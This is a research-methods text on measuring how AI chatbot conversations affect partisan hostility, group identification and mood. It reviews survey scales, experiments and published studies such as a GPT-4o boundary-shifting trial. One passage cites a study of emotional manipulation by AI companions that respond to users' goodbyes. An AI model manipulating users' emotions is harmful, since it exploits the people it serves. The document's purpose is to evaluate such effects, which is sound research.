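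d for the gap = 6 / 17 ≈ 0.35

The second figure is smaller because the gap includes random changes in a rating that the chatbot did not affect. If people's two ratings tend to rise and fall together, subtraction cancels some of this noise and the second figure increases. Evaluators should report both ratings with their confidence intervals, along with the gap so that readers can compare the result with earlier research.

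### Countries with many parties

Subtracting one party's rating from another's works badly in the Netherlands, where 13 parties sat in parliament during a survey in 2020 and 2021. One solution is to subtract the average rating of all the other parties from the rating of a person's own party. But a Dutch voter may like two or three parties about equally, which makes it unclear which one counts as their own.

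Kasper, Schumacher and Bakker (2025), in *Establishing the Construct and Predictive Validity of Brief Measures of Affective Polarization*, use a measure that avoids this question. The political scientist Markus Wagner proposed it in 2021, and it describes how far a person's ratings are spread out:

average = Σ (vote share × rating)

spread = √ Σ [vote share × (rating − average)²]

The sign Σ means "add up over all parties", and the vote shares add up to 1. Suppose three parties won 50%, 30% and 20% of the vote, and someone rates them 8, 2 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The average is (0.5 × 8) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 5) = 5.6. The spread is then:

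√ [0.5 × (8 − 5.6)² + 0.3 × (2 − 5.6)² + 0.2 × (5 − 5.6)²] ≈ 2.6

A person who gives every party the same rating has a spread of 0, whether that rating is 1 or 9. Weighting by vote share makes dislike of a large rival affect the spread more than dislike of a fringe party. Like the gap, the spread can grow because someone likes a favourite party more or because they like a rival less, so researchers still need the separate party ratings to tell which.

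Rating 13 parties before and after a conversation is tiring, so Kasper and colleagues tested whether people could rate fewer. They used a survey that had asked 5,613 Dutch adults about all 13, though not everyone could rate every party. They recalculated the spread of ratings for every possible selection of parties and checked how closely each result correlated with the full version. Selections of four parties had an average correlation of 0.62, below the 0.80 they considered acceptable, but individual selections ranged from 0.24 to 0.92. The best selection combined larger parties from across the political spectrum, while the worst consisted mostly of small parties with similar views.

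The researchers then repeated the exercise with election surveys from 39 countries. Three to five parties were enough if they were large and ideologically varied, and size mattered more than variety. In Germany, a measure based on only the Social Democrats, the Christian Democrats, the Greens and the Alternative for Germany had a correlation of 0.93 with the full measure.

A poor choice of parties can reverse a finding. On the full measure, more polarized Dutch people were slightly more satisfied with democracy, but they appeared less satisfied when the measure included only certain sets of four parties.

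These tests compared different people at one time and did not track changes in the same people. Kasper and colleagues also caution that the score's level may depend on how many parties it includes. An evaluator should therefore use the same parties and vote shares throughout. It also makes sense to add any party the AI system discusses, however small, and to report its rating separately.

### Scales with several parts

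Campos and Federico (2025), in *A New Measure of Affective Polarization*, argue that the difference between two thermometers is too simple to capture what divides partisans. Their scale has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and it covers three things:

- **Othering** is the belief that partisans of the two sides are fundamentally different from one another.
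- **Aversion** is disliking and avoiding members of the other party.
- **Moralization** is seeing one's own party identity as a reflection of basic right and wrong.

The three headings come from Finkel and colleagues, who in 2020 compared American partisanship to religious sectarianism and later wrote their own scale. The appendix to *A New Measure of Affective Polarization* sets the two scales side by side. The table shows the statements as a Democrat would see them, some shortened.

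| Part | Campos and Federico | Finkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Othering | Democrats are very different from Republicans. Republicans live in a different world from us. Republicans act in ways we could never understand. | I feel distant from Republicans. I am different from Republicans. However hard I try, I can't see the world as they do. |
| Aversion | I would not want a Republican friend. I would want to stop seeing a friend who turned out to be Republican. There are people I like who are Republicans (reversed). | My feelings toward Republicans are negative. I hate Republicans. Republicans have lots of negative traits. |
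| Moralization | My identity as a Democrat is connected to my core moral beliefs. It reflects my beliefs about right and wrong. It is rooted in moral principles. | Republicans are immoral. Republicans are evil. Republicans lack integrity. |

To score the Campos and Federico scale, a researcher subtracts the answer to the reversed statement from 8, then averages the three answers in each part. The total score is the average of all nine answers. Among partisans in a survey of about 2,000 Americans in December 2022, the averages were 4.56 for othering, 2.55 for aversion and 5.08 for moralization. These partisans tended to see the parties as different and their own partisanship as a moral matter, but most did not want to cut off friends.

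The three parts are only partly related. Othering correlated with aversion and with moralization at 0.50 to 0.60, but aversion and moralization correlated with each other at only about 0.25. A person can therefore score high on one part and low on another, which is a good reason to report three scores. Campos and Federico also relate each part to anti-democratic attitudes.

Their scale is reliable by the usual tests. Answers within each part were consistent (coefficients of 0.78 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect). The researchers surveyed the same people three times over about half a year, and agreement over time (from 0 to 1) was 0.84 for the total, 0.78 for aversion, 0.71 for othering and 0.67 for moralization. The scale worked much the same way for Democrats and Republicans, so comparisons between them are fair.

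Stability over months is useful for a long study, but it does not show that the scale would pick up the effect of a ten-minute chat. Few people are likely to reconsider their friendships in ten minutes, even if they feel colder toward a political group afterwards. A feeling thermometer is probably better for a short conversation.

The two scales differ most on moralization. Finkel and colleagues' three statements are all accusations against the other party, while Campos and Federico's three are all about a person's own identity. Suppose a chatbot convinces the voter that being a Democrat is a moral calling. Her moralization score on the Campos and Federico scale might rise from 5 to 6.5. That would raise her total by 0.5 even if she felt the same about Republicans, so it would be wrong to report the total as "hostility."

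Campos and Federico made their choice for a statistical reason. When they tested statements about the other party's immorality, people's answers grouped with their answers to the othering statements instead of forming a separate part. They also object to Finkel and colleagues' overall score, which is defined mainly by the aversion statements because a more conventional model did not fit the data. These are fair criticisms of a general theory of polarization. But Finkel and colleagues' statements directly cover whether people see their opponents as evil, so they suit an evaluator who wants to know whether an AI system has that effect.

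*Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale* (McMurtrie, Philipp and colleagues, 2024) presents a different scale with the same name as Campos and Federico's, so researchers should say whose scale they use.

### How strongly people feel

Two people can both rate Republicans at 20 on a feeling thermometer when one is furious with them and the other hardly thinks about them. The thermometer misses this difference because it measures valence, not arousal. *Beyond Valence* (Kasper, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the Netherlands, where thermometer answers correlated at 0.90 with answers to a plain question about how positive or negative people felt.

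To measure arousal, the researchers added one question about each party: "How intense are your feelings about [party]?" Answers ranged from 0 (very mild) to 10 (very intense). They surveyed about 1,000 people in each of three countries, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. People who liked a party generally reported more intense feelings about it. Some people who disliked a party reported strong feelings, while others reported very mild ones.

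Kasper and colleagues average a person's intensity ratings across parties to get an overall score. They use an average because a spread would be 0 for both someone who is furious with every party and someone who is indifferent to all of them. This average correlated only weakly (between 0.18 and 0.29) with the usual index, the spread of likes and dislikes, so it adds information that the index lacks. In the Netherlands, for example, people with more intense feelings took part in politics more, while the spread of likes and dislikes had no clear relation to participation after accounting for intensity.

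This does not show that intense feelings make people politically active, because people who are already active may feel more strongly about parties. People also have to judge their own intensity, and someone may call a conviction "intense" while feeling calm. Even so, the question takes little time to ask and could reveal an effect that a thermometer would miss. If the voter rated Republicans at 28 both before and after a conversation, but her intensity rose from 3 to 8, the chatbot would have turned a mild dislike into an intense one.

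Kasper and colleagues also offer a formula that combines valence and intensity into a single number, but they recommend it mainly for studies that can include only one variable.

For a short conversation about politics, a reasonable minimum is to ask three questions both before and after it: a feeling thermometer for each party's voters and an intensity question about the other party's voters. An evaluator mainly worried about people avoiding each other should add the social distance questions, and one worried about people seeing opponents as evil should add Finkel and colleagues' moralization statements.

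### Survey mode and who responds

The way researchers collect answers also affects them. In 2012 and 2016, the American National Election Studies surveyed some people face to face and others online. Tyler and Iyengar found that the average gap between the party ratings was larger online, by 7.9 degrees in 2012 and 8.8 degrees in 2016. They could not tell which answers were more accurate, since people may hide their hostility from an interviewer or exaggerate it when alone at a screen. The difference is large enough to distort the trend over time. In the combined surveys, the gap grew by 27.1 degrees between 1980 and 2020, but Tyler and Iyengar estimate an increase of 18.9 degrees for face-to-face interviews alone.

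In a randomized experiment, everyone normally answers through the same survey mode, so the mode should not create a false difference between conditions. It becomes a problem when researchers compare an online study with a face-to-face one, or change modes between the first and second ratings. Having the chatbot ask the questions is also risky, because people might answer it as politely as they would answer an interviewer. Putting the questions on a separate survey page avoids this.

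Surveys about politics also attract people who care about politics. Tyler and Iyengar compared the election survey with the much less political General Social Survey and found that the election survey contained too many strong partisans. Correcting for this made little difference, reducing the growth in the gap since 1978 from 30.9 to 29.3 degrees. In 2020, strong partisans recruited through the two surveys also gave similar ratings of the presidential candidates. These results suggest that the problem is small in a large academic survey, but people who volunteer to chat with an AI system about politics may still be atypical. Evaluators should report how many of their participants are strong partisans and check whether the effect differs for them.

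Political questions might also make people more hostile. To test this, Tyler and Iyengar randomly assigned 1,000 people to answer either some 40 political questions or questions about subjects such as phones and food, and then to rate the parties. The gap between party ratings was 2.7 degrees smaller after the political questions, with a 95% interval of roughly −9 to +3. A large increase is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible. Researchers can probably ask about the minimum wage before asking about Republicans without inflating hostility much. The experiment does not rule out demand effects, because no participant had just talked with a chatbot trying to change their mind.

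Events outside the study can also change results. *Measuring affective polarization* lists the balance of power between the parties as one factor. If an eight-week study of an AI assistant runs across an election, people may feel differently about the other party because it has just won or lost. Researchers can separate that change from the assistant's effect only if a control group answers on the same dates.

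## Measuring group identity and bonding

A rating of 75 on a feeling thermometer shows that the minimum-wage voter likes Democrats, but not whether she thinks of herself as one. Most people would rate nurses warmly without identifying as nurses. A football fan can be furious with his club all season and still identify with it, saying "we lost" after a defeat.

Liking a group and identifying with it are different, even among its members. In *Five Dimensions of European Identity* (La Barbera and Capone, 2016), 195 Italian students rated statements about being European from 1 to 10. Statements about being glad to be European averaged 6.1, but statements about how important being European was to their identity averaged 4.2. The two scores correlated at 0.69, so one accounts for about half of the variation in the other. A chatbot might therefore make someone gladder to be European without making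 being European more important to their identity.

Identification is also different from hostility toward outsiders. Brewer argues in *The Psychology of Prejudice* that the two are independent, and that much discrimination comes from favouring one's own group rather than disliking another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise notes that findings challenge the older view that strong identification leads directly to bias. If a chatbot strengthens the voter's identity as a Democrat, an evaluator still has to ask her separately how she feels about Republicans.

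### Statements about belonging

The most detailed general measure, from *Group-level self-definition and self-investment* (Leach, van Zomeren and colleagues, 2008), has 14 statements covering five components of identification. *German Social Identification Scales* (Roth and Mazziotta, 2015) adapted it to 15 statements, three for each component, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives one statement for each component, worded as it might be for a Democrat.

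| Component | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solidarity | Feeling tied and committed to the group | I feel a bond with Democrats. |
| Satisfaction | Being happy to belong | I am glad to be a Democrat. |
| Centrality | How much membership matters to the person's self-image | Being a Democrat is an important part of how I see myself. |
| Self-stereotyping | Feeling similar to a typical member | I am similar to the average Democrat. |
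| Homogeneity | Seeing members as alike | Democrats are very similar to each other. |

Researchers average the answers within each component. They can also combine the first three components into a "self-investment" score and the last two into a "self-definition" score. A single total score is harder to justify, because La Barbera and Capone found that a model with one underlying trait fitted the students' answers poorly, while a model with five components fitted them well.

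As with the polarization scales, a total score can hide which component has changed. If a chatbot convinces the voter that Democrats are all alike, her total rises even though she feels no closer to anyone. Solidarity is the component closest to in-group bonding, so an evaluator interested in bonding should choose it in advance as the main outcome.

For a shorter survey, Good Medicine's *group identification scale* has four statements that work for almost any group. They cover feeling tied to the group, being similar to its other members, having a sense of belonging and having a lot in common with the others. People answer each one from 1 to 7, and the score is the average.

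Political scientists have a scale for identification with a party. *Expressive Partisanship* (Huddy, Mason and Aarøe, 2015) used four questions: how important being a Democrat is to the person, how well the word describes them, how far they think of themselves as one, and how often they say "we" instead of "they" when talking about Democrats. The combined score accounted for people's campaign activity better than strong views on the policies they cared about. It also distinguishes weak from strong partisans, which a yes-or-no question about party cannot do. This matters because social identities have their greatest effects among people who identify strongly, according to an entry in the scale archive of GESIS, a German social science institute.

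The question about "we" measures how often someone habitually uses the word, which ten minutes with a chatbot can hardly change. This scale is therefore more useful for sorting participants at the start of a study, or for studies that last weeks, than for detecting the effect of one conversation.

Evaluators should also consider measuring more than one identity. Kuppens (2026) points out in *Who cares about groups?* that researchers usually ask about one group at a time. If a chatbot persuaded the voter to think of herself as a low-paid worker first and a Democrat second, a study that measured only her identification with Democrats would record a loss and miss her stronger identification with low-paid workers.

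### Overlapping circles

Some researchers use pictures instead of statements. SPARQtools' *Inclusion of Other in Self* (2022) describes the original version of one such measure, in which people see seven pairs of circles, with one circle for themselves and one for another person. They choose the pair that best describes the relationship and are scored from 1 (no overlap) to 7 (most overlap).

Tropp and Wright relabelled the second circle as the person's group. According to a University of Michigan slide, they ask people to choose the pair of circles that best represents "your own level of identification with your group." *Continuous Inclusion of Other in the Self* offers online versions with labels that researchers can change. One version has extra pairs at the low end, which would help in studying a new group, where most people start with little or no overlap.

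The circles item takes seconds to answer and avoids long lists of similar statements. But a move from 3 to 5 does not show whether the voter came to like Democrats more, feel more similar to them or care more about being a Democrat. A single answer also contains more random error than an average of several, so the circles work best alongside the solidarity statements.

### Identity fusion

William Swann and his colleagues developed the idea of identity fusion to explain why some people will make extreme sacrifices for a group. *On the Nature of Identity Fusion* (Gómez, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2011) describes fused people as seeing their group as a family of irreplaceable individuals. People who merely identify with a group may feel loyal to it as a category but see its members as interchangeable. According to *The Dynamic Identity Fusion* (2016), a fused person's personal and group identities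 can be active at the same time and reinforce each other.

The older measure has five pictures, each showing a small circle for the self and a larger one for the group. People count as fused only if they choose the picture in which the small circle is completely inside the large one. Of 357 Americans who answered about their country, 27% chose that picture. Researchers score answers only as fused or not fused, so they record no change when someone moves from the first picture to the fourth.

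Gómez and colleagues therefore wrote seven statements, which people rate from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree):

- I am one with my country.
- I feel immersed in my country.
- I have a deep emotional bond with my country.
- My country is me.
- I'll do for my country more than any of the other group members would do.
- I am strong because of my country.
- I make my country strong.

The score is the average, so it can register small changes, and it is fairly stable. When 620 Spanish students answered again after six months, their scores correlated at 0.71 with their earlier ones, compared with 0.56 for the pictures and 0.44 for a common identification scale. Both fusion measures were also better than the identification scale at predicting how willing the students would be, six months later, to fight and die for Spain.

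Saying that one would die for Spain is very different from doing it, and none of these students faced that choice in reality. Fusion is still the most relevant measure for studying whether an AI system could draw people into a violent movement. Researchers cannot ethically try to increase participants' fusion with such a movement, but they could test whether a chatbot increases fusion with a harmless group, such as a sports club.

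### Creating a group from nothing

People already have years of feelings about parties and countries, so it is hard to tell how much of their bond with these groups an AI system created. Minimal group experiments, which prompted social identity theory, can avoid this problem by using trivial groups.

Their allocation task measures favouritism. In this simplified version, a participant chooses one column, which sets how many points, worth money, a member of each group receives:

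| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of own group | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Member of other group | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |

Option C gives both people the same number of points. Option E gives the most to the member of the participant's own group, but even more to the outsider. Option A puts the member of the participant's own group 6 points ahead of the outsider, but gives that member 12 fewer points than option E. A simple score is the average lead a participant gives their own group over many such choices. The options and numbers are varied so that people cannot just repeat an answer.

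To test an AI system, researchers could tell all participants that a coin toss had put them in the Blue group. Half would then chat with an AI about cooking, and the other half with an AI that called them a fellow Blue and talked about what Blues have in common. If the first half favored Blues by an average of 2 points and the second half by 4, the AI's talk of Blues would have added 2 points. Without the cooking condition, the researchers might have credited the AI with all 4 points, although the label alone produced 2 of them.

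In a harder test, the AI would invent the group. It might tell people that their answers make them "pattern thinkers", while control participants read the same label on an ordinary survey page. In both tests, the solidarity statements should come after the allocation task, since seeing them first could lead participants to favour their group only because they think the experiment calls for it. A positive result would show that an AI can start a bond, but not that the bond would outlast the experiment.

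### One group, two groups or both

An AI system can also change whom people see as part of their group. According to the common in-group identity model, developed by Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio, people treat outsiders better once they see them as members of a larger shared group. In this model, people can see two groups as one group, as separate groups, or as distinct groups within a larger one (a "dual" view).

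Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, tested whether a chatbot could change these views. They analysed answers from 658 White, non-Latino American adults, who discussed immigrants from Latin America with GPT-4o. Everyone first wrote a sentence or two about how different groups should live together. They then had five rounds of conversation, with replies of about 150 words from the model. Chance decided which instructions the model followed:

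- **Common identity.** Stress a shared American life and play down differences.
- **Dual identity.** Argue that people can be both American and Latin American, and that both identities have value.
- **Separate identity.** Stress differences in language and values and the problems of living together.
- **Control.** Change the subject to technology in daily life.

Afterwards, participants rated nine statements, three for each view. One statement for the separate view was "I see immigrants from Latin America as a separate group from Americans." Participants also rated their belief in the value of diversity, their willingness to give immigrants things such as money or clothes, and their willingness to act on immigrants' behalf, such as by petitioning. Finally, they could leave an email address for up to three organisations that help immigrants.

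The table shows the control group's average and how far the other conditions' averages differed from it. An asterisk marks a difference whose 95% confidence interval excludes 0.

| Outcome | Control average | Common | Dual | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing one group | 4.06 | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Seeing both | 4.66 | +0.10 | +0.57\* | +0.14 |
| Seeing separate groups | 3.40 | −0.50\* | −0.46\* | −0.05 |
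| Belief in diversity | 3.78 | +0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Willingness to give | 3.07 | +0.18 | +0.12 | −0.07 |
| Willingness to act | 3.45 | +0.40\* | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Email sign-ups (0 to 3) | 0.27 | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.09 |

Jeboda and colleagues say the nine statements were rated from 1 to 5, but the average for "both" in the dual condition was 5.23, so the scale must have been longer. The effect sizes are easier to interpret. Conversations about common identity and those about dual identity each weakened the view that the groups are separate by about 0.3 standard deviations, and the dual-identity conversations strengthened the dual view by 0.39. Common-identity conversations did not detectably strengthen the view that the groups are one.

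The evidence on helping is weak. Willingness to act rose in the common-identity condition (d = 0.24), but there was no reliable difference in a test across all four conditions. With so many comparisons, one positive result could easily be chance. Few people left an email address in any condition, so a fall on that measure would have been hard to detect.

The separate-identity conversations had no detectable effect on any outcome. Jeboda and colleagues suggest that one conversation weakens group boundaries more easily than it creates them. But the study does not show that chatbots cannot divide people, because the model may not have delivered a very divisive message. When the researchers compared the transcripts with each intended message, the theme of shared American identity was about as strong in the separate-identity conversations as in the common-identity ones. The interval for the separate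 view (−0.37 to +0.26) also includes small increases.

A more serious problem for the positive results is that the researchers excluded far more participants from some conditions than from others. They asked participants what the chatbot had mainly talked about and planned to exclude anyone who answered wrongly. In the common-identity condition 65% answered wrongly, many of them choosing dual identity, although independent coders confirmed that the model had almost always followed its instructions. The researchers then accepted either common or dual identity as correct in that condition, but still excluded about 35% of its participants, compared with 25% in the dual condition, 8% in the separate condition and 2% in the control condition. Such uneven exclusions can undo the benefits of random assignment, because those who recognised the inclusive message may have been more attentive, or more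 sympathetic to it from the beginning. Comparing everyone assigned to each condition would avoid this problem.

The study also had no feeling thermometer or measure of identification. A participant might accept that immigrants are Americans while feeling no closer to them. The results therefore concern how people classify others, which is more like a belief than an emotional bond.

### The limits of the path model

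Jeboda and colleagues also used a path model, a set of equations estimated together, to test whether conversations increased willingness to act by making immigrants seem less separate. For the common-identity condition, the calculation is approximately:

indirect effect = effect on seeing separate groups × link between that view and willingness to act

0.055 ≈ (−0.50) × (−0.11)

The confidence interval for the result, 0.018 to 0.114, excludes 0. Even if the estimate is correct, this route accounts for only about a seventh of the 0.40-point difference in willingness to act.

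It also does not establish that one change caused the other. The study randomly assigned people to conversations, so the −0.50 is a causal estimate (exclusions aside). But the −0.11 comes from comparing people who already differed in many ways, since nobody was randomly assigned to see immigrants as more or less separate. Conservatives, for example, tended to see more separation (a correlation of 0.51) and to be less willing to act (−0.48), so politics could produce a link between the two even if neither affected the other. Wanting to help immigrants may also lead people to describe them as "one of us", or a conversation may have increased sympathy, which then changed both answers.

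Jeboda and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a separate experiment that directly changes how people classify immigrants. The link was also no longer statistically significant when they applied their original exclusion rule, which left 597 people in the sample.

### Three different bonds

A person may bond with an existing human group, with fellow users of an AI system, or with the AI itself, and researchers can easily confuse these bonds. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model and then temporarily restored it after widespread complaints. Some protesters may have missed the model, some may have enjoyed the company of other protesters, and some may have only wanted a product back. The survey items "I feel a bond with ChatGPT" and "I feel a bond with other ChatGPT users" would separate the first two motives, but "I feel part of ChatGPT" would not.

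| Bond | Suitable instruments | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| With an existing human group, such as Democrats | Leach statements, the party identity scale, group circles, fusion statements | Evidence on which of these detect the effect of one short AI conversation |
| With fellow users of an AI system | Leach or four-item statements that name the community, group circles | A validated scale made for communities of AI users |
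| With the AI itself | Scales of attachment to an AI, circles labelled with the AI's name | Evidence that the circles mean the same for an AI as for a person |

General statements adapt well to small or unusual groups. *Ingroup Identification Questionnaire Items*, for example, applies the Leach statements to students in a French programme, and researchers have also used the statements with Reddit members. The wording should name the people ("members of the Replika forum"), because "the Replika community" might make respondents think of the company or the companion. Evaluators studying an AI companion should ask about users' bonds with the chatbot, with their friends and with other forum members, since someone may grow closer to a chatbot while drifting away from friends, or find new friends through a forum about it.

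### Whether people count an AI as a member

An AI can also join a human group. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, an AI agent that Borges built and placed in his WhatsApp and Signal group chats for two months. Liv had a picture and a phone number. When it did not respond to a baby photo, the child's mother wrote, "Liv, why didn't you react to the photo of my son?" Borges and Gill believe that she was hurt and expected of Liv what she would expect of a human member.

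That is possible, but she may have been joking. The evidence comes from the builder's own account and twelve interviews with people in his chats, so it cannot show how common such reactions are. A person can also expect a reply from the agent without seeing it as "one of us."

Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) found a similar ambiguity in *Digital Companionship*, which surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika and interviewed 30 users. Participants described deep attachments and a sense of social inclusion, yet denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. People who treat an AI as a group member could therefore answer "no" to a single question about whether it is one.

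There seems to be no validated scale for measuring whether people see an AI as a member of their group. One cautious approach would be for researchers to ask participants to list everyone in the group before any mention of the AI, and note whether they include it. If the AI is called Liv, participants could then rate "Liv is one of us" and "I would feel let down if Liv ignored me" as separate items. The allocation task, in which participants divide money, works poorly for an AI because they may give it none on the grounds that it has no use for money.

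Evaluators should also ask how close the human members feel to each other. An agent that everyone calls "one of us" could bring the group together by organising dinners, or it could give members less reason to talk to each other. Researchers would have to randomly assign whole groups to have an agent or not to find out which happens, because everyone in a group chat encounters its agent.

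## Measuring mood and emotion

After ten minutes with the chatbot, the minimum-wage voter may be angry at Republicans, tense for no reason she could name, or calm. If she talks with it every evening for two months, she may also become more or less content with her life. Evaluators need different questions to measure a momentary feeling, a specific emotion and wellbeing over weeks, so they have to decide which of these matters.

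| What the evaluator wants to know | Instrument | Time span | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How pleasant and how activated someone feels | Two sliders | Right now | Two separate numbers, such as 0 to 100 |
| How much good and bad feeling someone has | PANAS, a checklist of 20 words | Anything from "right now" to "in general" | Two totals, each from 10 to 50 |
| Whether someone is angry, anxious, disgusted or enthusiastic about something | Two questions per emotion | Right after a message or conversation | An average from 1 to 5 for each emotion |
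| How well someone has been | WHO-5, five statements | The last two weeks | 0 to 100 |
| Whether someone has symptoms of depression | PHQ-9, nine questions | The last two weeks | 0 to 27 |

### Feelings in the moment

Sliders are the quickest option. *The Affective Slider* (Betella and Verschure, 2016) presents two that people can use without written instructions. The valence slider runs from an unhappy face to a happy one, and the arousal slider runs from a sleepy face to a wide-awake one. Researchers should keep the two scores separate. If they averaged them, someone happy and calm, who might score 80 for valence and 20 for arousal, would get the same 50 as someone furious, who might score 20 and 80.

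Betella and Verschure tested the sliders against an older scale made of cartoon figures. They analysed ratings of photographs from 309 people, about half of whom used each scale. The photographs' average ratings on the two scales correlated at 0.85 for valence and 0.86 for arousal. This shows that the two scales give similar average ratings of how pleasant or exciting a picture is, but not that the sliders can detect a small change in one person after a chat.

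Arousal is harder to label than valence. The original slider runs from sleepy to wide awake, while *Assessing the Effectiveness of Automated Emotion Recognition in Adults and Children* describes it as running from calm to excited. A person who is exhausted but too worried to sleep would score low on one version and high on the other. The Short Mood Scale, used in *The context matters*, avoids this by splitting arousal into calmness and energy. People complete "At this moment, I feel …" using two sliders for calmness (relaxed to tense, calm to agitated), two for energy (tired to awake, without energy to full of energy) and two for valence. An evaluator who suspects that a chatbot agitates people should use the calmness sliders.

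### The PANAS checklist

The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) has ten words for good feelings, such as "enthusiastic", "alert" and "proud", and ten for bad ones, such as "upset", "nervous" and "hostile". People rate how strongly they feel each one, from 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely). The instructions set the time span, and the versions listed by UC San Diego include right now, today, the past week, the past year and "in general". An evaluator measuring the effect of one conversation should choose "right now", because a ten-minute conversation can hardly change how someone feels in general.

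Researchers add up or average the ratings for the positive and negative words separately. According to PsyToolkit, American undergraduates who rated their feelings at that moment averaged totals of 29.7 for positive feelings and 14.8 for negative ones. Since the lowest possible total is 10, most people have few negative feelings for a soothing chatbot to reduce. The positive words describe energetic feelings, so a conversation that leaves someone calm and sleepy could lower her positive score.

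The totals for positive and negative feelings are not opposites. Brandeis University's *PANAS-GEN* reports that the negative total correlates at 0.65 with a common depression questionnaire, and the positive total at −0.29. Subtracting one total from the other would hide which had changed, as it does with thermometer ratings of political parties.

### Specific emotions

The voter's negative total rises by 3 whether her rating of "hostile" or her rating of "nervous" goes from 1 to 4. A longer version, the PANAS-X, has 60 items and gives separate scores for fear, hostility, sadness, guilt and other feelings, according to the University of Wisconsin. It has no separate score for disgust, and 60 items are a lot to answer after a short chat.

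It is usually simpler to ask about the emotions of interest directly. An evaluator could ask, "How angry do you feel right now about Republicans who oppose a higher minimum wage?", with answers from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Two words for each emotion make the score more reliable:

- **Anger:** angry, furious
- **Anxiety:** anxious, worried
- **Disgust:** disgusted, revolted
- **Enthusiasm:** enthusiastic, excited

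A question about an emotion should name its target, because a voter who reports anger could be angry at Republicans, at a policy or at the chatbot for lecturing her. The question can also specify when the person felt the emotion. In an experiment described in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants said goodbye to a chatbot, which then replied. The researchers showed them that reply again and asked how they had felt right after receiving it. This ties the rating to one message, although participants still have to remember the feeling.

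### Why anger and anxiety differ in politics

Anger and anxiety are both unpleasant and activating, but they can lead to different behaviour. *Is a Worried Citizen a Good Citizen?* (Valentino, Hutchings and colleagues, 2008) found that anxiety led people to look for information and learn from it, while anger made them look for less. *Election night's alright for fighting* (Valentino, Brader and colleagues, 2011) used a randomized experiment, a 2008 survey of voters and election surveys going back to 1980, and found that anger did more than anxiety or enthusiasm to get people to take part in politics. A chatbot might therefore lead people to campaign if it makes them angry, but to read the news if it makes them equally anxious.

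Later reviews support only part of this. *The Associations Between Discrete Emotions and Political Learning* (Graf, Donath and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 66 publications on how emotions relate to attention to politics, information seeking, discussion and knowledge. In experiments, anger went with slightly more learning (a correlation of 0.11, interval 0.03 to 0.19), the opposite of what the 2008 study would suggest. The correlation for anxiety was 0.06, and its interval (−0.04 to 0.15) included zero. The two intervals overlap so much that the review does not show that anger is linked to more learning than anxiety is. Both relationships are small, since a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in learning.

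In *A Meta-Analytic Assessment of the Effects of Emotions on Political Information Search*, Funck and Lau (2024) found that anger, anxiety and enthusiasm were all weakly related to how much people said they searched for information. When researchers recorded the searching itself, the links with anxiety and enthusiasm disappeared.

Emotions may affect what people look for more than how much they look. *Emotional responses shape the substance of information seeking under conditions of threat* describes an experiment on terrorism that tracked what participants read. Anger drew their attention sooner to information about aggression, while fear was better at steering them toward information about defence. If this applies to chatbots, an evaluator who only counted the articles people opened would miss the difference.

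People may also struggle to tell their own negative emotions apart. In a British survey, Kasper and colleagues found that valence and arousal ratings together accounted for 73% of the variation in anger toward parties and 62% of the variation in fear. Anger, fear and even disappointment, which psychologists often class as a low-arousal emotion, had similar profiles. They suggest that people may feel something vaguely negative and give it whatever name appears in the survey. But each participant rated only one of the emotions, so the survey could not test whether the same person would distinguish between them. The questions were also about parties in general, and people may find it easier to name their reaction to a message they have just read.

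An evaluator with a reason to care about anger, such as a worry about political violence, should ask about anger and anxiety separately. If people's answers to the two are almost perfectly correlated, reporting one negative-emotion score is more honest than reporting two findings.

### Wellbeing over weeks

A person's mood on one evening is weak evidence of how their life is going. The World Health Organization's WHO-5 covers a longer period, with five statements about the last two weeks, such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits." People answer each from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). The researcher adds up the answers and multiplies the total by 4 to get a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

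The Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9, covers nine symptoms of depression, including poor sleep and "little interest or pleasure in doing things." People rate how often each has bothered them over the last two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and the total runs from 0 to 27. It is a screening tool, so a high score is a reason for a proper assessment, not a diagnosis. It is a poor measure of improvement in healthy people because they start near 0.

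Neither questionnaire is suitable immediately after a single chat, because nearly all of the two weeks it covers came before the chat. Both suit studies that follow users for a month or more, with at least two weeks between measurements so that the periods do not overlap.

The PHQ-9's last question is about thoughts of death or self-harm, so researchers need a plan for responding before they ask it. *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that taught mindfulness skills to university students. The researchers excluded anyone who scored above 14 or reported any such thoughts, and gave them information about mental health services. This precaution was sensible, but it means the results don't apply to the people a chatbot might help or harm most.

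### Sampling feelings during the day

In experience sampling, people report how they feel when prompted at random times during the day, usually on a phone. They rely less on memory than people asked on Sunday how they felt all week. *The Application of AI to Ecological Momentary Assessment Data in Suicide Research* distinguishes experience sampling from diaries, which people typically fill in once a day, and from event-based sampling, in which people report when a particular event occurs. Evaluators studying a chatbot can use random prompts to learn how people usually feel, and event-based reports to learn how they feel before and after each chat.

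The questions have to be short because people answer them many times. *A machine learning-based ecological momentary intervention for mental health promotion in youth* describes a trial in which young people rated from 1 to 7 how "good", "relaxed", "satisfied", "scared", "down" and "sad" they felt. They received eight prompts a day for ten days and then six a day for thirty, 260 in total. In a study of a companion chatbot, it would make sense to add "I feel lonely", one of eleven statements in *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood*.

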